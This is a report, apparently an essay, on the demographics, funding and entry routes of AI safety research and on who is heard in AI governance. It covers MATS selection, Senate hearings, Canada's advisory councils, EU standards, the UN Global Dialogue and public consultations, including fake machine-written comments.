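The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a model to find articles on almost any topic commonly linked to AI safety or security. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research.

According to ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, 21% of articles had an author at an American institution and 12% had one at a Chinese institution. Germany followed with 5%, then the United Kingdom and India with 4% each. No African or Latin American country was in the top ten. Among the most-cited articles, the American share rose to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%.

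India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, but its articles averaged 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones. Part of that difference is probably because India's articles are newer on average and have had less time to be cited.

ETO's figures include only articles with English titles and abstracts, so they undercount China and probably other countries too. They also assign researchers to countries by institution, so a Nigerian researcher at Stanford counts as American. That researcher may well know how AI systems fail in Lagos, but the figures don't show how many such people there are.

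Closer ties with ethics researchers would bring more social science and law into AI safety, but largely from the same countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who writes about bias in AI, found 389 papers with authors at American institutions, compared with 79 for Britain, 60 for China and 25 for India. Africa, Latin America and South Asia were thinly represented in that research too.

Charitable funding for AI safety is more concentrated than the research. Of the 2,328 conference papers classified, 120 credited Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. The next charitable funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was credited in ten. But 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, so most of this research gets its money elsewhere, presumably from universities, companies and governments.

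Dependence on one funder matters more for non-profits that do policy work, campaign or train newcomers. A spring 2026 survey of the field's hiring needs includes a guess that Coefficient supplies well over half of all charitable money for AI safety. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, estimates that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient won't fund some broad categories of project, and applicants it rejects for that reason have few other funders to approach.

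### Getting in

People usually enter the field's organised core through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under a mentor. One of the best known is MATS, whose autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%, for the previous round, in summer 2026. Applicants could choose several research tracks, so the rows below overlap.

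| Track | Applied | Received an offer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The MATS scoring system favours people who already do similar work. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer. If two applicants scored 80 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience would keep 80 and the one from a distant field would drop to 64. That may be a sensible way to choose someone to study the inside of a language model, but it puts a good sociologist at a large disadvantage.

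Some of the hurdles seem to have little to do with later performance. MATS (2026) examined several rounds of its own selection and found that a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Mentors rated only the people who got in, which makes a link between test scores and ratings harder to detect. But the pattern held in three cohorts, and MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Either change should help applicants from other fields.

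Another of its recommendations, to highlight references from AI safety organisations for reviewers, could have the opposite effect, because people who already know someone in the field would benefit most. These references had a stronger link to selection than any other type.

Women are a minority of applicants to MATS, but the selection process doesn't seem to be the reason for the gender imbalance. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women made up 24% of the applicants who gave their gender in the seventh cohort and 31% in the tenth (summer 2026). Across the seventh to tenth cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met the mentors' standard, so the imbalance arises mostly before anyone applies. The figures for race are too incomplete for a similar comparison.

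Women seem to be underrepresented across AI, not only in safety. According to figures compiled by WomenTech Network, women made up about 31% of AI professionals on LinkedIn worldwide in 2024 and 17% of people who received American research doctorates in AI that year. The gender balance may depend more on the choice of subject than on whether the work is in safety. Among applicants to two earlier MATS programmes, interpretability was the most male-dominated interest and AI governance the most female-dominated. More places in governance would therefore probably bring in more women, as well as more people with backgrounds in law and social science.

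Programmes have tried several ways of widening entry. In 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with a central, partly blinded process, but the success rates of men and women hardly changed. More women had applied, but MATS could not tell whether this was because of its own efforts or wider changes. MATS has since moved to three rounds a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

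AI companies now offer their own routes into safety research. In September 2026, OpenAI began a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, with ethics and privacy among its priorities. It runs until February 2027, so it has no results yet. Fellows in Anthropic's programme have worked on technical questions such as how one model can pass its traits to another through unrelated data. Each programme depends on a company that its fellows might later need to criticise.

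The number of fellowship places has grown. According to the same survey of hiring needs, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's headcount for the entire field a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. More recent fellows may have worse prospects, because organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise them and so prefer recruits who can already work independently. Few programmes train managers, operations staff or other people who don't do research, though employers say these posts are among the hardest to fill.

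Most of this expansion has created more places for people with much the same skills. The Black in AI Safety & Ethics fellowship is an exception, at least in what it has helped produce. It supported Silva's research on how safety papers treat race.

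## Who is heard by lawmakers, standards bodies and summits

Safety researchers compete with companies, trade associations and campaigners for the attention of the people who write the rules on AI. Witness lists, membership lists and spending records are good evidence of who gets access to those people, but weaker evidence of who influences them, because an official can ignore a witness or take advice from someone who isn't on any list.

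### Witnesses before the US Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the 15 hours of recordings and labelled each of the 21 witnesses by the interest they represented. The table gives the total for each label.

| Leach's label | Witnesses | Examples |
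|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft |
| Technology industry, but formerly or alongside another field | 5 | Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
| Government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

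Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but their share depends on how they are counted. Eight (38%) have only an industry label, while 13 (62%) have an industry label either alone or alongside another. The 13 include people who were hardly there to speak for the industry, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, who used to work at Google. Leach also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which doesn't match the paper's own list.

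The list's gaps are clearer than industry's exact share of it. No witness came from a trade union or patients' group, and by Leach's labels none came from a current civil society organisation. The closest was David Evan Harris, a Berkeley scholar who also advised a Californian initiative on technology and democracy.

Leach goes further and argues that senators adopted the industry's view that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to lead. In one example that fits this argument, Altman said at the first hearing that he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and did not mention that caveat.

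In other examples, the senator spoke before the witness, so the testimony can't have prompted the remark. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised his worry about AI that promotes the values of the Chinese Communist Party at the first hearing, before Dally testified about preserving America's lead. Some senators evidently held these views already, and may even have chosen witnesses who shared them. We can't tell from a witness list whether witnesses influenced senators or were chosen because they agreed with them.

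Testifying also did not guarantee influence. Bengio and Russell, two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said he didn't think it would happen.

In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also held a closed meeting attended mostly by technology chief executives, with some civil society representatives. According to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was too general to divide anyone. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who attended, described a "power differential in the room" between groups focused on people and companies focused on competition.

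### Advice to the American states

Congress has passed little legislation on AI, so states have taken on much of the work. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up a committee to study AI. They read all 18 of the reports that these committees had published.

The reports often recommend wide participation. Wisconsin's committee thought workers should "have a seat at the table", and New Jersey's wanted the state to put underserved communities first. But of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. One of those three was affiliated with a governmental organisation.

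Migineishvili and colleagues give a full count only for New Jersey. For the other states, they describe a general pattern in which industry and government took part heavily and fewer panels included unions or community groups. Kentucky's committee, for instance, heard from officials, Microsoft and Google. The pattern is plausible, but we can't judge its strength elsewhere from one state's numbers.

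The study also compared the risks in the committees' reports with those in a large catalogue of research on AI risk. Industry-heavy committees did not consistently play down discrimination, as would be expected if a committee's membership determined what went into its report. Half of the reports mentioned that AI can work worse for some groups than for others, compared with 17% of the research documents.

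The reports covered severe risks much less. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, compared with 48% of the research documents. About three of the 18 mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. So the concerns of AI safety researchers in the narrow sense were missing too. The comparison is a bit unfair, as Migineishvili and colleagues accept, because the catalogue's documents were written to classify risks, while a state committee may mostly be deciding whether to buy a chatbot.

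The committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks. The researchers gave each report up to two points per sector for its treatment of benefits and up to two for risks. The reports earned 83% of the possible points for benefits in government services and 58% for risks. They mentioned no risks in farming. Industry's presence might explain this tilt, but so might the committees' instructions, since 11 of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a reason for creating the committee.

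Excluding companies does not by itself bring in other groups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group the state's governor convened, names 22 outside reviewers of its draft. Twenty list a university or research institute, including eight from the University of California, Berkeley, and four from Harvard. None of the 22 lists a company, a union or a community organisation.

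Some of the same experts appear repeatedly. Bengio, Toner and Harris testified in the Senate hearings and reviewed California's draft. Bengio also sits on Canada's new national council on AI, as does Gillian Hadfield, another of California's reviewers. These are sensible people to ask, and there is no sign that they sought to keep anyone else out. But because the three lists share names, the advice is less varied than their combined length suggests.

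### Canada's council and its critics

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced the council on 2 October 2026. Its 13 members include Bengio and Hadfield; Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare; Louis Vachon, a former bank chief executive; and Patrick Pichette, a former Google finance chief. The council will advise on making AI safer and protecting democracy, and also on speeding up adoption and building up Canadian AI companies. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers and their departments remain accountable for the decisions.

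Within days, campaigners protested in an open letter. AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* groups the members by background and finds many from government, universities, finance, technology and consulting, but no clearly designated representative of civil society. It also finds no dedicated place for Indigenous peoples, workers, disabled people or young people.

They base their case on what the missing people know, as well as what those people have at stake. They argue that the council lacks people who understand how social policy works, how technology affects young people's mental health, or how inequality becomes part of institutions. This argument is stronger than a complaint about numbers because the government itself had said that AI requires "an increasingly wide range of expertise and experience".

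Their first demand would be hard to meet by adding seats to the council. In the letter, they ask for Indigenous participation through a separate process between governments, designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis bodies. They also name nine other kinds of group that should have meaningful representation. Giving each of the nine one seat would expand the council from 13 members to 22, and each new member would have to speak for a very large group with divided views. A single member for "youth", for example, could do little more than remind the others to consider young people. The new members would also have only an advisory role.

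In November, the government created a second council, on AI and culture. It has 14 members (Nichols, *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*, 2026), and its job is to help government and the creative sector through the changes that AI is driving (Canadian Heritage, *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council*, 2026). This gives the arts far more room than they could have expected on the main council, but leaves them outside the body that advises the prime minister on the whole strategy. The letter calls for permanent places in that body and describes the government's 30-day public consultation in 2025 as inadequate.

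### European standards and the code of practice

Technical committees do an important part of the European Union's rule-making on AI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets broad requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and technical standards turn these into detailed instructions. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing these standards. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies.

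Companies have good reasons to take part in standards bodies, since they know what their engineers can measure. But the people writing a standard for a hiring tool must also decide how many wrong rejections are tolerable, and for whom. That is a value judgement, and disabled job-seekers have at least as good a claim to make it as consultants do.

A 2012 EU regulation gives European organisations representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses access to standards work and allows them to receive public money for it. They can comment and argue, but national standards bodies cast the votes. Standards take years of meetings to write. A large company can assign an employee to follow every one, while a consumer group has to spread a few people across toys, electrical goods and AI.

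The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models looks much more open. It sets out how companies such as OpenAI and Google can meet their duties under the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, 13 independent experts led the drafting, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Participants could comment on successive drafts, but model developers also had their own workshops with the people in charge.

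These companies also had leverage that charities lacked and that attendance lists don't show. The code is voluntary, so it needed their signatures to be of much use, and they could withhold them if they disliked the final text. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Money

Political spending is another fairly well-documented route to influence. In the United States, the group Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 congressional elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes a patchwork of state AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

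On these two figures alone, the side that favours looser rules therefore had about six times as much money. A leading donor to the side that favours stronger safeguards was itself a frontier AI company with a commercial interest in the rules, so this was not a contest between industry and the public. People who want strict rules and distrust all the companies had no fund of that size.

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers lobbying on competition law, privacy and many other subjects, so the share that concerned AI safety is unknown. It also doesn't measure what the money achieved, since a company may spend heavily because it is losing, or may not need to spend anything because officials already agree with it.

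### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, had a short guest list. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, including China, the United States, three African countries and two from Latin America. Companies, academics and some civil society groups also attended, but they could not change the declaration during the meeting because the host government published it on the opening day. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

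Companies had a more formal role at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them made commitments on the safety of frontier models. The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger and covered subjects such as jobs and the environment, which gave more groups a reason to attend. But the United States and Britain, two of the governments most important to frontier AI, declined to sign its final statement.

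India hosted the first of these summits in the Global South in February 2026. It was useful to civil society groups partly because it helped them prepare for a different forum. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how a coalition it runs with a research centre in Delhi drew up proposals during and after the summit and submitted them to the United Nations.

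### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Unlike the summits, it is open to every member state by right. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls it the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate.

Reports differ on how many people took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EJIL: Talk! gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. The Global Network Initiative's account of a talk by the two co-chairs gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The highest participant count is almost twice the lowest, perhaps because some figures are for registrations and others for attendance.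 Any claim of inclusion based on turnout therefore depends on which figure is cited.

Participants outside government needed accreditation, and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. This is a reasonable way to keep a UN meeting manageable, but it excludes anyone harmed by an AI system unless an organisation takes up their case. Organisations and individuals could also contribute in writing, and IT-Online reports that they made more than 1,500 submissions in the months before the meeting.

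At the UN's AI governance dialogue, who could speak depended on the session. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* set aside an hour and a half for statements by senior government representatives, then an hour and a half for governments and other participants together. APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups, gave a keynote address in a joint session of this kind. In the thematic discussions, both states and other participants could speak if they signed up beforehand. Both could also apply to co-chair these discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

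Afterwards, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. But they thought women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in it, and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly. They also asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to a panel, which suggests that participants had lacked both.

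Very few people had any power over the Dialogue's summary. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that set up the Dialogue, two co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. For 2026 they were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Nobody negotiates the summary, so even governments had no formal drafting rights. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight.

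By contrast, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. They will take contributions from everyone else into account, but only governments will decide what is agreed. Civil society, which had nearly equal standing in writing a non-binding document, will therefore have less when governments start to negotiate.

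It is unclear whether the coalitions influenced the 2026 summary. They had asked for it to adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI, and to name uses that might deserve a ban or moratorium, such as mass surveillance with biometric data. CADE lists the protection of human rights and of children among the summary's recurring themes, alongside investment in computing power and skills. These themes overlap with the coalitions' requests only in general terms. The EU, Australia and Uruguay had also called for AI grounded in human rights in their own statements, so the human rights theme could easily have come from them.

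Governments were themselves divided on it. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. Access to the technology was the subject most countries seemed able to agree on. A forum that gives poorer countries an equal voice may therefore spend less time on preventing harm than safety campaigners would like. But losing access is itself a harm to a country that depends on AI systems controlled elsewhere, as the order to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 showed.

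### Reserved seats

The simplest way to fix an unbalanced list is to set rules about who must be on it. The UN has done this for its new scientific panel on AI, whose annual report informs the Dialogue. No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, which guarantees at least 20 nationalities and prevents one company or university from dominating. One co-chair must come from a developing country and one from a developed country. Candidates must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

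The UN has filled the panel under these rules, so expertise can clearly be combined with geographical balance. But the rules reserve no seats for workers, patients or other affected groups, because members are chosen for their knowledge of AI and related fields. An expert from a poor country will often know more about conditions there than an expert from California, but may have little in common with people whose benefits a welfare algorithm has wrongly cut off.

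Reserved seats also do little for members who lack support, as the elected residents of Providence found. A union representative on a standards committee would need an engineer to consult. Giving a few groups seats with staff and a vote would probably help more than giving many groups seats without either.

### Paying for people to come

Travel money would help groups that cannot afford to attend. The General Assembly's resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for representatives of developing countries to take part in the Dialogue. Contributions are voluntary and must be made public. Under these rules, a technology company could pay for its critics' flights. Publishing the donation lets others judge whether the critics have softened their criticism, but a general UN travel budget would avoid this conflict of interest.

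Europe's public funding for consumer groups and unions in standards work is a longer-running example, and it covers years of participation rather than one trip. It has kept these groups in the process, but it has not given them a vote or nearly as many representatives as companies can send. Funding also doesn't remove every obstacle. A campaigner whose ticket is paid for still needs a visa and someone to do her job while she is away.

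The Global Network Initiative reports that, at a gathering in Geneva after the Dialogue, an outgoing co-chair spoke of deliberately bringing in the missing voices next time. The UN has since appointed new co-chairs, who did not make that promise. Supporters of a Citizens' Track also want organised public discussions to feed into the Dialogue, which would reach people who would not travel to New York.

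### Publishing who met whom

Seats and travel grants only help with meetings that people know about. Since 2014, members of the European Commission and its most senior officials have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Campaigners use these records to compare how often companies and other groups get meetings, and a neglected group can cite them when asking for one. American officials have no general duty to publish such meetings. The public learned of Amazon's warning about Fable 5 from the press, not from an official log.

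A log would have recorded the warning, but not how much it mattered. Entries usually give a name, a date and a few words on the subject, and an official may forget a meeting with one person and act on a text message from another. Logs are much more useful when the authority also publishes successive drafts of a rule, with the reasons for each change. A reader could then see that a clause was removed days after a company that disliked it met with officials. The timing might be a coincidence, but officials would have to explain the change.

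## What happens when governments ask everyone to comment

Public comment periods let almost anyone who has time to write take part without an invitation or travel, including people who cannot get a meeting with an official. How officials handle the comments after the deadline varies much more, because they often have no duty to answer them.

### From notice to decision

In the United States, federal agencies have had to seek comments on most new rules since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes its proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and anyone can comment before a deadline. The agency must respond to the significant points when it issues the final rule. If it doesn't, a court can block the rule. In 2024, the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly addressed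 a problem raised by commenters.

To commenters, a request for information looks similar, but the agency usually issues it before drafting anything. It may lead to a strategy or a report, and officials have no general duty to respond to the comments. The White House used this weaker form in February 2025 to collect ideas for its AI Action Plan, which would set out the new administration's policy.

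The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) gave respondents 37 days to send one response each, of up to 15 pages. Officials promised only to take the comments into consideration. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, so readers would have trouble tracing even a sentence that officials copied into the AI action plan.

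The notice fixed the plan's purpose in advance, which was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and spare companies from burdensome requirements, so anyone who thought dominance was the wrong goal had to say so in reply to a question about how to achieve it. In *Assuring Inclusive AI*, Oman (2025) complained that the notice addressed "interested parties" rather than the public and left out explicit social concerns. This complaint is only partly fair, because officials encouraged "the American people" to respond in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), and the notice's long list of suggested topics included risks, privacy, safety standards and intellectual property.

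### Two readings of the same comments

NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025) contains 10,068 responses. NITRD, the federal office that collected them, had already removed duplicates and submissions it considered non-responsive, but did not say how many. Two groups of researchers then used language models to sort the remaining responses.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, analysed the responses to help officials find good policy ideas. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 of the responses, or 93%, came from individuals. About 95% of those concerned copyright, and many dealt with AI's effects on artists. IFP judged over 90% of the individual responses to be extremely short, non-substantive and negative, so it concentrated on 721 submissions from organisations, which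 yielded 4,784 recommendations.

That choice suits IFP's purpose, but it meant selecting submissions by sender rather than by content. If only slightly more than 90% of the individual responses fitted IFP's description, about 900 did not. IFP would have excluded those 900 along with the rest, and they would outnumber the organisations it included.

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), discarded only 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. It sorted the others into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" (which included venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "Civil Society". The last category covers far more than charities and campaign groups, because the paper's instructions to the model also put every individual, university, government body and trade association in it, along with any large company whose main business is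 not technology. The US Chamber of Commerce and PepsiCo therefore count as civil society. Under the instructions, Boeing does too, although Lockheed Martin, another big defence contractor, counts as Big Tech.

By IFP's count, individuals must make up about 95% of this civil society, yet little of the paper's account of what civil society wants draws on their responses. Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely, all from organisations. Their description of civil society as concerned with fairness, accountability and legal redress comes largely from 11 academic, professional and campaigning bodies. The main exception is a paragraph on 463 responses that offered no detailed proposals but expressed deep distrust of AI, often describing its use of creative work as theft. The paper also calls the whole collection a representative snapshot of American opinion. It can't be, because respondents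 volunteered, and artists and their supporters had a reason to write in that most Americans lacked.

Suppose an illustrator sent three sentences asking that AI companies get her permission before training on her drawings. In IFP's analysis, she would be one of 9,313 individuals, and her request would not appear in the list of recommendations. In the Harvard analysis, she would probably be grouped under civil society, along with trade associations that may have argued against her. Summarising 10,000 documents requires filters and categories, but officials who read only the summary will see only the requests that were kept, so they should at least know what the filters removed.

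### What reached the plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the 755 comments from organisations. Many organisations had asked for training in AI skills, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and business, and the plan promised all of these. Many had also asked for a federal privacy law and safeguards on high-risk uses, but the plan included no privacy law and hardly any such safeguards.

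It did not mention copyright, the subject of nearly all the individual responses. When the White House announced the publication of the comments in April, it had listed topics from chip manufacturing to scientific research, but not copyright.

People worried about severe risks from advanced systems got a little more of what they asked for. IFP had counted 605 recommendations on gathering evidence about AI's risks, including standard tests and systems for reporting incidents. The plan backed evaluations of AI systems and research into how they work, so that people can control them better.

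Carvão and colleagues found that several large technology companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, asked in their submissions for federal law to override state laws on AI. The plan had no legal force, so it couldn't override state laws, but it did direct federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on some kinds of funding.

The companies did better than the artists, but officials might have written much the same plan without reading any comments. The administration had committed to fewer rules before it asked for comments. For some of its promises on education, the plan cites executive orders that the president had already signed. Few organisations had asked for the campaign against "woke AI" that became one of its priorities.

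The artists' comments had no visible effect on the plan's text. President Trump argued in his speech launching the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, but that position does not appear in the plan. The comments may still influence the national strategy for AI research, since NITRD (2025) planned to consider them when updating it.

### Australia, the United States and Colombia

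The Action Plan's difficulties have arisen under more than one administration. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three earlier consultations, including one by the Biden administration on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Open models | National AI roadmap |
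| Time open | 9 weeks | 5 weeks | 8 days |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of the published submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| What followed | A response linking concerns to measures | A report that did not show how comments had affected it | The final roadmap, six days later |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. It had six days to do so, and the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

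On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, the American official in charge told an audience that his agency had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation. Aaronson's earlier *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) found that the people who commented probably had a direct stake in the question and did not represent everyone open models might affect.

Australia's government did considerably more. It held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, which together drew 549 participants, slightly more than the number of written submissions. In its January 2024 response, the government took up points from named organisations and an anonymous individual, and it set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialised oversight. The timing may also have helped. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully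 demanded money from welfare recipients, so Australians had a recent example of how an algorithm could harm them.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, since they trace its expert group to the submissions. They also criticise all three for hearing from less than 1% of the population. In Australia, 1% would have meant about 260,000 submissions. Officials could hardly have read that many, and the submissions might still have come from the same sorts of people. Their evidence on who replied is more persuasive. Of Colombia's 73 responses, 42 came from academics, three from civil society organisations and one from someone listed only as an individual.

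### Canada's sprint and its rival

Canada got a far bigger response in a single month. *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the innovation department, ISED, reports that more than 11,300 people and organisations gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions in October 2025. A task force of 28 experts also contributed 32 reports.

The web version, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, reports that 35% of participants came from the technology sector, but this counts only the 1,860 who named a sector, or about a sixth of all participants. Of the 3,146 who gave their age group, only 120 were under 25.

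The department used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers, and people checked the results. According to Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the department aimed to categorise at least 90% of the answers correctly. At 90% accuracy, about 6,500 would be miscategorised. Readers also can't tell how common each opinion was. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the department reported a strong demand for attracting AI talent without making clear who, or how many people, had expressed it.

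The bigger problem may be how the summary handles disagreement. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) ran the 32 expert reports through two AI tools and compared the results with the official version. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. Geist found that the official version presented trust in AI as a goal everyone shared. He was comparing one set of AI summaries with another, so his own tools might have exaggerated the conflict. Scassa reached a similar view by reading the official document. Its body mentions calls for strict regulation, penalties and liability laws, but its conclusion refers to "regulatory clarity" and a consensus on certification, audits and public education.

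Geist could make his comparison because the department had published the experts' reports in full. It also released the raw survey data, and the White House published the comments it received. Publishing this material let outsiders check the official accounts, though it didn't guarantee that anyone's view would count.

Some groups refused to take part. In an open letter, they objected to the short deadline and to a task force without civil society groups or human rights experts. The letter gathered more than 160 signatures in October 2025 and later reached 275. The task force also had no Black member until Black academics protested and the government added a law student. FIPA, a British Columbia group that campaigns for privacy and access to information, said the survey's questions put economic benefits ahead of AI's harms.

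In January 2026, these critics opened their own People's Consultation on AI, which ran until 23 March and had guides for both beginners and people who knew the subject well. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* describes proposals to tax companies that benefit from AI. Several submissions cited a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had cut off the perpetrator's access to ChatGPT over violent activity but had not told the police.

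The 65 submissions were far fewer than 11,300, but at least 12 came from group discussions, so more than 65 people were involved. Marita (2026), who took part in one of these groups, looked through some of the other submissions and found that many raised the same issues, such as regulation, privacy and copyright. The organisers sent everything to ministers on 30 March and asked them to take it into account and, if possible, to acknowledge receipt.

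The government published its strategy in June. Ministers call it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" in ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The official summary had recorded calls for stronger intellectual property law, consent and fair payment for creators. Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026) found that the word "copyright" did not appear in the strategy's 50 pages, although the minister had promised to address the subject.

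### Comments that nobody wrote

People can flood an open consultation with fake comments. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies in support of the repeal had generated about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent. A college student who opposed the repeal had sent 7.7 million under invented names.

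Those comments mostly repeated stock phrases. In 2019, a Harvard student, Max Weiss, showed that software could make every comment different. He used GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. His comments made up more than half of the 1,810 the government received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

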